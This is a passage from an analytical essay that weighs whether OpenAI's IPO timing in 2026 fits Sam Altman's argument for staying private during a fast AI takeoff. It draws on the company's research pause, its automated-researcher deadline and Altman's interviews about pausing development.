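Under Altman's June argument, OpenAI would list later if a takeoff looked faster. Nothing published between 8 and 25 June would have made one look much faster. GPT-5.6, released that month, fell short of OpenAI's High threshold. Private evidence might have been more striking, but SpaceX's shares are a simpler explanation for what changed in those 17 days.

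The evidence grew stronger in the autumn, in OpenAI's figures and METR's. Yet in December, Brockman was still talking about a 2027 listing. If Altman's argument had determined the date, one might have expected it to move later.

The two can be reconciled in several ways. A target of a year is broad enough that OpenAI could have moved its plans from February to November without anyone outside noticing. Only a little over five months of 2027 fall within the "next year" that Altman gave his staff. The growing need for cash may have pulled the other way, as he said it could. His argument also depends on expectations, so results that matched OpenAI's forecasts would have given the company no reason to change the date. In September it announced that it had built its research intern on schedule.

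But if OpenAI lists in 2027, it will have been public for months by March 2028, its deadline for the automated researcher. A company whose main aim was to be private while AI took over its research would not plan to list just beforehand. Altman might expect the real takeoff to come much later, or he might have decided that OpenAI can't wait for it.

The summer pause helps distinguish the June reason from the September one, because the two have opposite implications for the listing date. When OpenAI slowed its research and delayed a training run, it made its own takeoff look slightly further off, which by the June argument would make an early listing a little more attractive. The effect on any takeoff was probably small, since OpenAI's researchers moved much of their computing to other models. By the September argument, the same troubles that led to the pause were a reason to wait, and OpenAI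 did wait.

Altman gave the sceptics their best reply in September, when he returned to the other half of what he had told staff, that there might be good reasons to be private while the technology was changing quickly. He told Axios that models were becoming superhuman in many of their abilities and that "we are just sailing in unknown waters". He told Fortune that society had to contend with the models "at each level of capability", and that OpenAI had discussed pausing as it reached new levels. He said OpenAI's complicated structure existed for moments like this, because the company had to be able to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders". He had talked about similar "strange decisions" in 2023, which makes his reasoning in June look less like an excuse invented for the occasion.

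However, his quoted answers on the timing of the IPO were about safety, and self-improvement is only one way AI could become unsafe. The structure he was defending would also remain after a listing, since the OpenAI Foundation would still appoint the board. Shontell (2026), in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, reports that he would have no problem defying his investors if he needed to pause or stop development. If he means that, he could do it at a listed company too, though he would have to do it while the share price fell.
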